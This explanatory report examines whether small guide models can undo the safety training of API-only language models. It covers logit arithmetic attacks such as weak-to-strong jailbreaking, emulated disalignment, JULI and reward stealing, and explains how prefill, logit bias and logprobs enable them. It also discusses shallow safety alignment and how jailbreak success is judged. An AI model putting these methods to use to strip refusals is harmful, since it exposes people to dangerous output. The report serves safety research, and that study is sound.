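# Can small guide models undo the safety training of language models offered only through an API?

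## What a language model API reveals and what it lets users control

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. They then train it to hold a conversation and, through safety training, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks reword the request. The kind this report examines can leave the request unchanged and alter the reply as the model produces it. A small model that is cheap to run (the guide model) shifts the word-by-word choices of a large one (the target model).

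Researchers have used small guide models to undo the safety training of some models whose files anyone can download. But the developers of many of the most capable models keep them on their own servers. Customers reach these models through an application programming interface, or API, which accepts text from the customer's software and sends text back. Whether a guide model can steer a target through an API depends on what the API reveals about the target's word choices and how far it lets users alter them.

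### From scores to text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

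Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "My favourite hot drink is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66.5% | −0.41 |
| coffee | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24.5% | −1.41 |
| cocoa | 0.0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | −2.41 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability or logprob. Logprobs are more convenient than probabilities for very small numbers. They also preserve the differences between logits, so tea's logit and logprob are each exactly 1 higher than coffee's. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a full list of logprobs is as useful as a full list of logits for recomputing the distribution.

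The software running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Each step depends on the tokens already drawn, so a reply that opens with "cocoa" will continue to discuss cocoa, even though the odds were ten to one against that opening.

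A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, tea rises to 86.7% and cocoa falls to 1.6%. Temperatures above 1 bring the three probabilities closer together. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, replies can differ slightly between runs, which *The Instability of Safety* (2025) attributes to small inconsistencies in how graphics chips do arithmetic.

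### Why a refusal is a matter of probability

Safety training makes tokens that open a refusal ("Sorry") very likely after a disallowed request, and tokens that open an answer ("Sure") unlikely. The answer tokens still have some probability, because the softmax never outputs an exact zero for any token.

In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a safety-trained Llama 2 model from Meta with a copy they had retrained to answer harmful questions. The two models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first few tokens of the reply and grew more alike as it went on. Even so, more than half of the ten most likely tokens were the same in both models.

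Repeating a request can reveal answers that a model gives only some of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 disallowed requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 100 times each, with no jailbreak and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. For half of the requests, a second model graded at least one of the 100 replies as a harmful answer. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. This model is small and dates from 2023, so the figure of one half should not be applied to current models. But for current models too, a single refusal is only one sample from the distribution of possible replies, and is weak evidence of how likely the others are.

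Temperature also affects some prompts more than others. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of success separately for each of 100 disallowed prompts at a range of temperatures. The average hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts spread out considerably as the temperature rose.

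### Open-weight and API-only models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, see every logit at every step and replace any token before the next step begins. They can also retrain it to remove the safety training altogether. Retraining a very large model is expensive, so someone might prefer to use a small model to steer it.

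When a model is available only through an API, the provider runs it. Users send requests and receive whatever the provider chooses to return, perhaps after a filter has checked the text. Some APIs return only finished text, while others have offered numerical detail and fine controls that give users some of what the owner of an open-weight model has. These features fall into two groups, those that reveal information about the model and those that let users control it.

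### Read access

Read access is what the interface reveals about the target's next-token distribution. It comes in roughly three grades.

Full logits give the score of every token in the vocabulary at every step. Engineers use them to speed up large models through speculative sampling, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them against its own distribution.

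Top-k logprobs are the log-probabilities of only the k most likely tokens at each position. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, k can be at most 20, and a token in the reply that falls outside the top 20 gets a placeholder value of −9999. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* gives the same limit and the example of a classifier that labels a lukewarm restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. A business can use the logprobs to see how close the runner-up label came and send doubtful cases to a person. With k = 2 in the drinks example, a user would see the figures for tea and coffee and could work out that 9% was left over. In a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens would share that remainder, and the user could not tell how it was divided among them.

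Text-only access returns only the tokens the model produced, without their probabilities. This is enough for drafting a letter or summarising a document. Each reply still gives a little information about the model's output distribution, since it is a sample from that distribution.

### Write access

Write access is the control an API gives users over which token comes next. Every user can influence the reply through the wording of the request, but the features below act on the reply itself.

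Prefix continuation, or prefill, lets the user write the opening of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to recommend it. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* suggests starting the reply with an opening brace so that the model outputs structured data without pleasantries. Anthropic's later guide *Prompting best practices* also lists steering around unnecessary refusals among the uses that customers had found for prefill. Those customers had harmless requests, but prefill lets any user write the part of the reply where a refusal would appear.

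Logit bias lets users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI allows values from −100, which effectively bans a token, to 100, which effectively forces its selection. A publisher might use it to keep an unwanted word out of generated copy. Smaller values make a token more or less likely. Adding 2 to the logit for coffee in the example raises its probability from 24.5% to 70.5%. Users don't need to know the original logits, because the provider's server does the addition.

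Sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p, change how the software draws from the distribution without naming any token. People lower the temperature for consistent data entry and raise it for varied suggestions. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, cocoa would drop out because tea and coffee already cover 91%.

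Output-format constraints make the reply fit a template, such as a form with fields for a name and an email address, so that a company can feed it directly into a database. The server turns the template into a grammar and, at each step, rules out tokens that would break it. This lets the user control the reply's format, but gives them much less control over its content. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the template, so the model can still decline even if the template doesn't allow for a refusal.

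These features vary by provider and model, and the newest models tend to have fewer of them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and both logprob settings. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject non-default sampling settings, and the company's models have rejected prefill since the 4.6 generation. A reply to J_Kvt's forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirms that Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. Anthropic says it dropped prefill because its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of it unnecessary, so these changes should not all be read as responses to jailbreaks.

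### What steering needs from an interface

A guide model steers a target by adding a correction to the target's scores for the next token, which leads to a token the target alone would probably not have produced. This requires some read access and some write access. Read access provides the scores to correct, or at least the text so far, which the guide needs to fit its correction to the current point in the reply. Write access allows the corrected choice to be put into the reply, where it can affect the tokens that follow.

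The owner of an open-weight model can see its full next-token distribution and has complete control over which token comes next. An API can offer much of one and little of the other. When the model refuses and the user cannot alter the reply, logprobs only add detail about the refusal. A user who can supply a prefix but sees no logprobs has to choose its tokens without knowing how likely they are under the target model. There is therefore no single answer for all APIs. The significance of each feature depends first on how much of the distribution it exposes or how much control over the next token it gives, and then on which other features the same API offers.

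### How researchers score attacks

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of disallowed requests for which the attack gets an answer. The method they use to decide what counts as an answer is called the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues define a judge as a function that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They distinguish it from the criterion people care about, such as an expert's verdict that the reply breaks a stated policy. The judge is easier to apply than an expert's review, but it is often a poor substitute.

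Three methods of judging replies are common. Refusal-phrase matching searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. A classifier is a model trained to give each reply a risk score, and the reply counts as a success if its score is above a cut-off. A model grader is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues used, the grader first decides whether the reply is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, and the score is (s + c − 2)/8. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7.

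The same study applied all three judges to eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. Three of the attacks show how much the judges' results can differ.

| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
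| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under phrase matching and last under the model grader. The researchers found that 31 of 50 final replies from Vicuna, one of the models, merely translated the request back into English. Phrase matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give no help. Readers also can't convert one kind of score into another by assuming that some judges are stricter, because the classifier scores translation far higher than the grader does and the fictional scenes far lower.

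Two graders can also disagree because their instructions differ. In *JULI*, which introduces a guide-style attack, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) argue that existing graders give high marks to replies that agree to help but offer nothing usable. They propose the Info Score, a model-graded mark of up to 5 that puts more weight on how informative the reply is. On 520 requests to a small Qwen model with no attack, an older GPT-4-style grader gave full marks to 124 replies and the Info Score gave full marks to none. The Info Score also agreed best with human ratings of 120 replies, but this is only a modest reason to prefer it because the raters were two of the paper's authors.

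These problems affect comparisons across papers most, because each paper tends to use its own judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, recalculated the success rates of existing attacks, counting an attempt as successful only when three judges agreed. The rates fell most for attacks whose inventors had used the more permissive judges.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate, since most studies count a request as answered if any one of several replies passes. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, DeepInception and an attack that rewrites the request. They first allowed DeepInception one reply per request and the rewriting attack up to 25, and the rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When they allowed both at most five replies, which also meant cutting the rewriting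 attack from five parallel searches to one, its success rate was 50 points lower than DeepInception's.

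## How a small model's preferences are added to a large model's

The correction that steers a target usually comes from two small models, called a guide pair. The safe guide has had safety training, while the unsafe guide either never had it or lost it through further training. The software subtracts one model's scores from the other's, which cancels most of what the two share, such as grammar and general knowledge, and leaves an estimate of what safety training changed. The attack applies this change to the target in reverse.

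Zhao and colleagues call their version weak-to-strong jailbreaking, because weak models steer a strong one. At each step all three models receive the same request and the same reply so far. The software then combines their probabilities for every candidate token i:

p_new(i) ∝ p_target(i) × (p_unsafe(i) / p_safe(i))^a

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The products on the right don't add up to 1, so the software divides each of them by their total before it samples. The ratio in brackets is above 1 when the unsafe guide gives a token more probability than the safe guide does, and below 1 when it gives less. The exponent a sets the strength of the correction. The target behaves as usual at a = 0, the ratio applies in full at a = 1, and higher values exaggerate it.

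Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log p_new(i) = log p_target(i) + a × (log p_unsafe(i) − log p_safe(i)) + constant

The constant is the same for every token and normalizes the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The sum works equally well with logits, and methods like this are called logit arithmetic. The target's weights do not change.

### A worked example

Suppose the reply is about to begin and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The target and the safe guide both strongly favour a refusal, while the unsafe guide favours "Sure".

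| Token | Target | Safe guide | Unsafe guide | Ratio (unsafe / safe) | Result, a = 0.5 | Result, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 90% | 80% | 5% | 0.0625 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| Sure | 8% | 15% | 85% | 5.67 | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| The | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.00 | 6.4% | 7.3% |

At full strength, "Sorry" scores 0.90 × 0.0625 = 0.056, "Sure" scores 0.08 × 5.67 = 0.453 and "The" scores 0.02 × 2 = 0.040. Dividing each score by the total of 0.550 gives the last column. At half strength (a = 0.5), the software uses the square roots of the ratios, and the refusal "Sorry" remains the most likely opening. "Sure" overtakes it at a strength of about 0.54. Even below that strength, a reply drawn at random would often open with "Sure", as it would 43% of the time at half strength.

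The result also depends on the target's own probabilities. If the target had given "Sure" only 0.1% and "Sorry" 97.9%, the same guides at full strength would have left "Sorry" as the most likely token, at 57%. The more probability the target puts on refusing, the stronger the correction needed to overturn the refusal. Where the two guides give the same probabilities, the ratio is 1 for every token and the target's distribution does not change.

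### Why the ratio can undo safety training

A common way to do safety training is to reward a model for good replies while penalising it for moving too far from the model it started as, the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

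where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. This problem has an exact solution. For a reply y with reward r(y),

p_aligned(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is thus the base model with each reply reweighted according to its reward. With β = 1, a reply that earns 2 points more than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to it as it was before.

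Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) solve this equation for the reward in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Dividing the trained model's probability by the base model's gives exp(r(y)/β), apart from the constant Z. Anyone who can compare the two models can therefore work out the reward that accounts for their difference, without seeing the reward used in training.

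The same reweighting can be reversed to jailbreak a model. If the unsafe guide is treated as a small base model, then p_unsafe / p_safe is proportional to exp(−r/β), the inverse of the reweighting. The target is a large base model multiplied by exp(r/β), so multiplying it by this ratio cancels the reward and leaves the large base model. If the ratio is first raised to a power a, a factor of exp((1 − a) × r/β) remains. Some of the safety training survives when a is below 1. When a is above 1, the result favours the replies that safety training penalised more than the base model does.

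Suppose a small base model gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% as the first token, and a large base model gives them 10%, 70% and 20%. If safety training multiplies the weight of "Sorry" by nine in both, the large model opens with "Sorry" half the time. Dividing the small base model's probabilities by those of its safety-trained version gives a ratio nine times lower for "Sorry" than for the other two tokens. Multiplying the large safety-trained model's probabilities by these ratios, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, cancels the effect of safety training and restores exactly 10%, 70% and 20%.

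That example, like the whole argument, assumes that training changed both models in the same way. The equation itself always holds because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, any fine-tuned model is the solution for some reward, since one can define the reward as the log of the ratio. Only experiments can show whether the reward computed from a small pair also describes a much larger model. This is more plausible for models that one developer trained with similar data and methods than for models that share only a vocabulary.

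The unsafe guide is often not a base model. Zhao and colleagues mostly used a safety-trained model that they had retrained to comply with harmful requests. The ratio then reflects the effects of that retraining, which may not exactly reverse the original safety training. If the unsafe guide is a base model, it has usually had no training in conversation, so the ratio also reflects differences in how the two guides converse.

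The exact solution reweights complete replies, which requires calculating Z, a sum over every possible reply. No computer can do this, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the ratio to one token at a time and rescale the probabilities after each one. This approximation can give too much weight to an opening that looks promising but has few good continuations. Experiments are needed to measure how much this matters in practice.

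### A guarantee from the theory of forecasting

Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, arrived at the same formula by treating the three models as forecasters. For any text so far, they imagine two next tokens, one from before safety training and one from after it. The two are normally identical for a question about the capital of France, but they may differ for a disallowed request. The task is to forecast the token from before safety training. The target is skilled at this but has a systematic bias, while the unsafe guide is less skilled but doesn't have that bias. The safe guide serves as a forecast of the target's output.

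The theorem measures error by a proper loss, which is a penalty that a forecaster can minimise on average only by reporting the true probabilities. The usual choice for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually occurs. The result rests on two assumptions:

- The unsafe guide is calibrated. Across all the occasions on which it gives a particular forecast, the tokens that would have come before safety training occur with exactly those frequencies.
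- The safe guide is unbiased. Its forecast equals the target's average output across all the occasions on which the unsafe guide gives the same forecast.

Under these assumptions and cross-entropy loss, the formula with a = 1 lowers the expected loss by at least the KL divergence between the guides:

gain ≥ Σ p_unsafe(i) × log(p_unsafe(i) / p_safe(i))

The guides in the worked example have a divergence of 1.41. In situations like that one, the combined forecast would give the token from before safety training at least four times the probability that the target gave it, as a geometric average. When the guides agree, the guaranteed gain is zero. Lu and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the three forecasts has a better worst case. The theorem's main statement subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, which would make the combined forecast worse than the target, but the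 proof has them in the right order.

Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so the paper includes a weaker guarantee that doesn't need them. The guaranteed gain becomes the size of the shift that safety training caused, minus a penalty for the guides' error in estimating it. In an example with two tokens, the target gives "Sure" an average probability of 20%, and the true figure before safety training was 80%. Exact guides guarantee a gain of 0.83. Guides that capture half of the shift, measured in logits, still guarantee 0.64. If the guides instead move half the shift in the wrong direction, the bound is −0.95, so the combined forecast could be worse than the target's alone. Rough guides can therefore be good enough if they get the direction right.

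This explains why a simple sum can work with imperfect guides, but it predicts little about any particular model. Nobody can observe which token the target would have produced before safety training, so Lu and colleagues had to test their method by its success rate and by how well it preserved the target's mathematical ability. Good results on those measures are consistent with the assumptions but do not confirm them. The theorem also concerns accuracy in predicting what a base model would have written, and an accurate prediction may still be a useless answer. Lu and colleagues describe their account of safety training as a modelling choice, not a claim about what it really does.

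### Other ways to combine the same three models

The best rule depends on which proper loss is used. For cross-entropy, the best rule is to multiply by the ratio. For quadratic loss, which penalises squared errors in the probabilities, it is to add the difference between the guides' probabilities to the target's, then adjust the result if any figure falls below zero. In the worked example, "Sure" becomes 8% + 85% − 15% = 78%.

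| Rule | Sorry | Sure | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 10.2% | 82.5% | 7.3% |
| Addition | 15.0% | 78.0% | 7.0% |
| Hybrid | 5.6% | 86.8% | 7.6% |

The rules differ most for rare tokens. If the target gives a fourth token, "Teapot", a probability of 0.5%, the safe guide 0.01% and the unsafe guide 1%, it is an unlikely opening under all three models. But the unsafe guide's probability is 100 times the safe guide's, so multiplication gives "Teapot" a score of 0.5, higher than the 0.453 for "Sure", and makes it the most likely opening, at about 48%. Addition would leave it at about 1.5%. Addition, however, can adjust the target too little when the difference between the guides is informative but small in absolute terms.

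Lu and colleagues' hybrid rule combines the models' preferences by multiplication for tokens that the unsafe guide rates lower than the safe guide does, and by a scaled form of addition for the rest. This quickly lowers the probability of suppressed tokens and keeps the probability of rare ones from rising sharply. The rule has been proven optimal only for a vocabulary of two tokens. The evidence for real vocabularies is experimental, though in those experiments the rule did best against the target with the most thorough safety training.

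The harm from rare tokens seems to depend on the setting. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratio for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely 95%. This reduced factual errors in ordinary answers only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter cut-offs raised them to about 0.35. But they were not trying to overturn refusals, and overturning a confident refusal requires much larger ratios.

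### Where the arithmetic came from

Logit arithmetic began as a way to make models less offensive. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a pair of models no larger than itself. They trained one on civil online comments and the other on toxic ones, then subtracted the toxic model's logits from the civil model's and added the difference to GPT-2's. For 52% of ordinary prompts, GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. With the pair, that fell to about 12%, and the smallest pair did as well as the largest. They also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned the logprobs of the top 100 tokens.

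A second experiment in the same paper shows why a pair of guides works better than one. The researchers trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Used alone, the positive model tended to turn any subject into a discussion of films. Subtracting the negative model removes much of this effect, because both models favour the vocabulary of film reviews and differ mostly in sentiment. An attacker likewise gains from having a safe guide as well as an unsafe one, because the subtraction keeps traits shared by the two small models from carrying over into the large one.

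The film-review pair also worked in both directions. From neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive text half the time. Adding the pair's difference raised this to 94%, and subtracting it lowered it to 4%. The same arithmetic can steer a model towards harmful text as well as away from it, and Liu and colleagues warned that others could use the technique to generate hateful text.

Two later projects applied the same sum to whole courses of training. In one, emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues added the difference between a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its base model to the 70-billion-parameter base model, to find out which abilities come from a model's original training and which from fine-tuning. In one example, the models are asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours places but doesn't single out the right one. The large base model gives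 weight to the right city but also to his year of birth. Combining them produces the right city. Averaged over three model families, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the large chat model's gain in factual accuracy over the small one.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed the sum as a substitute for training a large model, which takes more computation. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter guides, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model closed 88% of the gap to Meta's chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Its rate of toxic output on one of those tests dropped from 67% to zero. In a separate test, the small guide had learned to put four hash signs before the final answer to a maths problem, and the steered large models did so more than 99% of the time. The correction can thus make a token the most likely choice even when the target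 had given it almost no probability.

A steered large model does not always outperform its small guide. On one programming test, the steered 13-billion-parameter model solved 66% of problems, while the small coding model solved 69% by itself.

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, needed no new mathematics. The earlier projects subtracted an untuned small model's predictions from a tuned one's and added the difference to a large model without safety training. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking starts with a large model that has safety training and reverses the order of subtraction.

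### What each variant needs

Several other attacks keep the target's scores but replace the guide pair with something else. Wang and colleagues write them in a common form, as the target's logprobs plus a bias for each token. The attacks differ in where the bias comes from, which determines what an attacker needs.

In emulated disalignment, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, the pair consists of a safety-trained model and its own base model. The method samples from

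p_new(i) ∝ p_base(i)^(α + 1) / p_aligned(i)^α

which is the weak-to-strong formula with the aligned model as both target and safe guide, its base model as the unsafe guide, and a = α + 1. The strength is always above 1, so the result goes past the base model. The derivation is the one above with the sign of the reward reversed. If safety training rewards safe replies, a model that minimises that reward will favour the others. Zhou and colleagues needed no further training, but they did need the full distributions of both models. Developers who offer a model only through an API rarely publish its base model, so the method doesn't fit such targets. Anyone who has the base model already has a strong model without safety training, and the method only makes it more harmful.

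JULI, by Wang and colleagues, replaces the guide pair with a single small network that takes the target's logprobs at the current position and outputs a bias for each token. The network has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the target and never receives the text of the request. It therefore has little knowledge to add and works by picking out tokens to which the target already gives some probability. A guide pair, which receives the whole conversation, can supply content as well as steer the target's choice of tokens. The network's drawback is that the attacker must train it on logprobs collected from the target, whereas a guide pair can be prepared before querying the target. With an 8-billion-parameter target, Wang and colleagues measured running times of 0.71 seconds for JULI and 1.39 seconds for weak-to-strong, which has to run two extra language models.

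Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, estimate the safety reward directly. They collect a safety-trained model's replies to disallowed requests and fit a reward model, a small model that scores text, so that it rates those replies above others. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. The attack then subtracts the reward:

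log p_new(i) = log p_target(i) − α × r(i) + constant

Here r(i) is the reward for continuing the text with token i. Much like emulated fine-tuning, the method assumes that the reward for a whole reply splits into contributions from single tokens. It also reduces the strength for tokens that barely change the reward, so ordinary words keep their usual probabilities.

Qian and colleagues fitted the reward model once, on a Llama model, and used it against Gemma and Qwen models as well. An attacker who reuses it doesn't need a smaller model from the target's family. This method takes more computation at each step, because the reward model has to score every candidate token separately. With ten candidates and a reward model an eighth of the target's size, it takes about 2.25 times as much computation as running the target alone. By comparison, using two 7-billion-parameter guides with a 70-billion-parameter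 target adds only about 20%.

| Method | Source of the correction | What the attacker needs besides the target's scores | Fit with an API-only target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | Difference between two small models | A guide pair with the target's vocabulary | Possible in principle |
| Emulated disalignment | Difference between the aligned model and its base | The aligned model's own base model | Poor, as the base model is rarely public |
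| JULI | Small network that reads the target's logprobs | Logprobs from the target to train the network, and its vocabulary | Designed for it |
| Reward Stealing | Reward model with its sign reversed | Replies from some safety-trained model, and a score for each candidate token | Possible in principle |

All four methods need an interface with enough read and write access, so they are "possible in principle" only where one exists. Zhao and colleagues suggested that their attack would extend to closed models that reveal some of their logits, but tested it only on open-weight models.

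### How firm a barrier the vocabulary is

Adding scores token by token makes sense only if every model uses the same tokens. Suppose the target has a single token for "cocoa" while the guides split it into "co" and "coa". The guides then have no score for the target's token, and their score for "co" also covers "cobalt" and "cobweb". Weak-to-strong, emulated disalignment and proxy-tuning therefore all require a shared vocabulary. Models from different families can still be combined if they share one, as some do.

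A model's vocabulary can be public even when its weights are private. Liu and colleagues point out in their proxy-tuning paper that OpenAI publishes the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, even for closed models such as GPT-4. Wang and colleagues note that Google's Gemini models share a tokenizer with Gemma, its open-weight family. A public tokenizer is enough for JULI, whose network only has to know which token each score belongs to. A guide pair also requires small models trained with the same vocabulary, which exist for only some closed models.

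When the models have different vocabularies, the method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can convert each model's predictions about tokens into predictions about bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds every valid way to split the text so far into tokens, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then groups these splits by the byte that would come next and adds up the probabilities in each group. After "hot co", for example, the tokens "cocoa" and "coconut" would both count towards the letter c. All the models then predict over the same 256 possible bytes, so the usual formula applies.

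Hayase and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, which come from a different developer and use a different tokenizer, to transfer the small pair's training in following instructions. On a set of school maths problems, the large model's score rose from 55% to 77%, although the small tuned model scored only 52% by itself. The correction therefore worked on a model from another family, and the steered model used abilities that the guide lacked.

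For open-weight models, a vocabulary mismatch requires extra computation but causes few other problems. English text averages about four and a half characters per token, so generating it byte by byte takes several times as many steps. The problem is harder with an API, because the conversion adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could continue the text, and an API that returns only the most likely few leaves out most of them. Reward Stealing doesn't need this conversion, since its reward model can score the text that each candidate token would produce, but it can score only the candidates that the API returns.

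## Why changing a few tokens can be enough

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking recalculates the target's probabilities at every token, but at most tokens they barely change. Safety training seems to alter a model's choices mainly at a few points in a reply, especially at the start. A guide therefore only has to change those choices, and the target writes the rest of the answer itself.

### Where safety training shows up in a reply

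To find these points, researchers give the same request and the same partial reply to a safety-trained model and to a counterpart that was never safety-trained or has been retrained. They calculate the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a safety-trained model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 8% and "The" 2%, while its base model does so 10%, 70% and 20% of the time. The divergence is 1.76. If, later in the reply, the safety-trained model gives three candidate words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the base model gives them 55%, 33% and 12%, the divergence is only 0.005.

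Zhao and colleagues used this measure to show that safe and unsafe versions of Llama 2 differ most at the start of a reply. They averaged it over 500 samples and saw the same pattern when the request came with an adversarial prompt. The models shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens early in the reply, and the overlap grew as the reply got longer. Most of the tokens that the unsafe model prefers are therefore already among the safe model's top candidates, so a guide only has to reorder a short list. A safe model with 13 billion parameters diverged more from the 7-billion-parameter unsafe model than the smaller safe model did. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model is more resistant, though two models of different sizes would differ somewhat anyway.

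Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named the pattern shallow safety alignment. They had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to 330 requests, then compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token of those answers. In both families, the two versions diverged far more over the first few tokens than later. The chat version of Llama 2 began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

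To test how much depends on these openings, the researchers used stock refusals to begin the replies of the base models, which have no safety training. This made the models look almost as safe as safety-trained ones. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests by itself, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when its reply began with a refusal, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

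They also did the reverse and gave the Llama 2 chat model the start of a harmful answer. It went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. The rise supports the idea of shallow alignment, but the levelling off counts against a strong version of it, since more than two-fifths of the replies were still not harmful after forty tokens.

The pattern also appears in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is newer than the 2023 models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of its replies, falling to about 0.5 later on. Some of this divergence reflects style rather than safety, since the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

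Retraining a model to comply with harmful requests mainly changes the opening of its replies. When Qi and colleagues retrained the Llama 2 chat model this way, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few training steps, and its predictions changed most for the first tokens. Unsafe guides are often made by this kind of retraining, so the two guides' predictions are likely to differ most at the opening, where the target's own safety training has also had the most effect.

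### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the examples that models learn from. People who write model replies for training rarely begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. In the extreme case, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero and every later token a probability of one. The whole answer would have a probability of zero, as the developer wanted, but anyone able to supply the first token would get the rest.

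Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, a training step pushes up that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. When a base model gives "Sorry" a 10% chance, the push is proportional to 0.9. Once the reply reads "Sorry, I", the same model may already give "cannot" a 95% chance, and the push is proportional to only 0.05. The base model can already finish a refusal that has been started, so training mostly changes how the refusal begins.

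Their proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain, but they observed something weaker. In the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the probability of the next token in a prepared reply rose sharply after the first few positions, then settled at roughly one half. That is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do, but it is far enough from certainty that the theorem describes only a tendency, and some learning may still happen at later tokens.

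### Decisions later in the reply

A model tends to continue in the direction of the preceding text at any point in a reply. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and found that the model could switch to answering, even after a long stretch of refusing. They conclude that the depth of safety training is only part of the problem, because a model also needs to be able to turn back from a harmful continuation wherever it starts.

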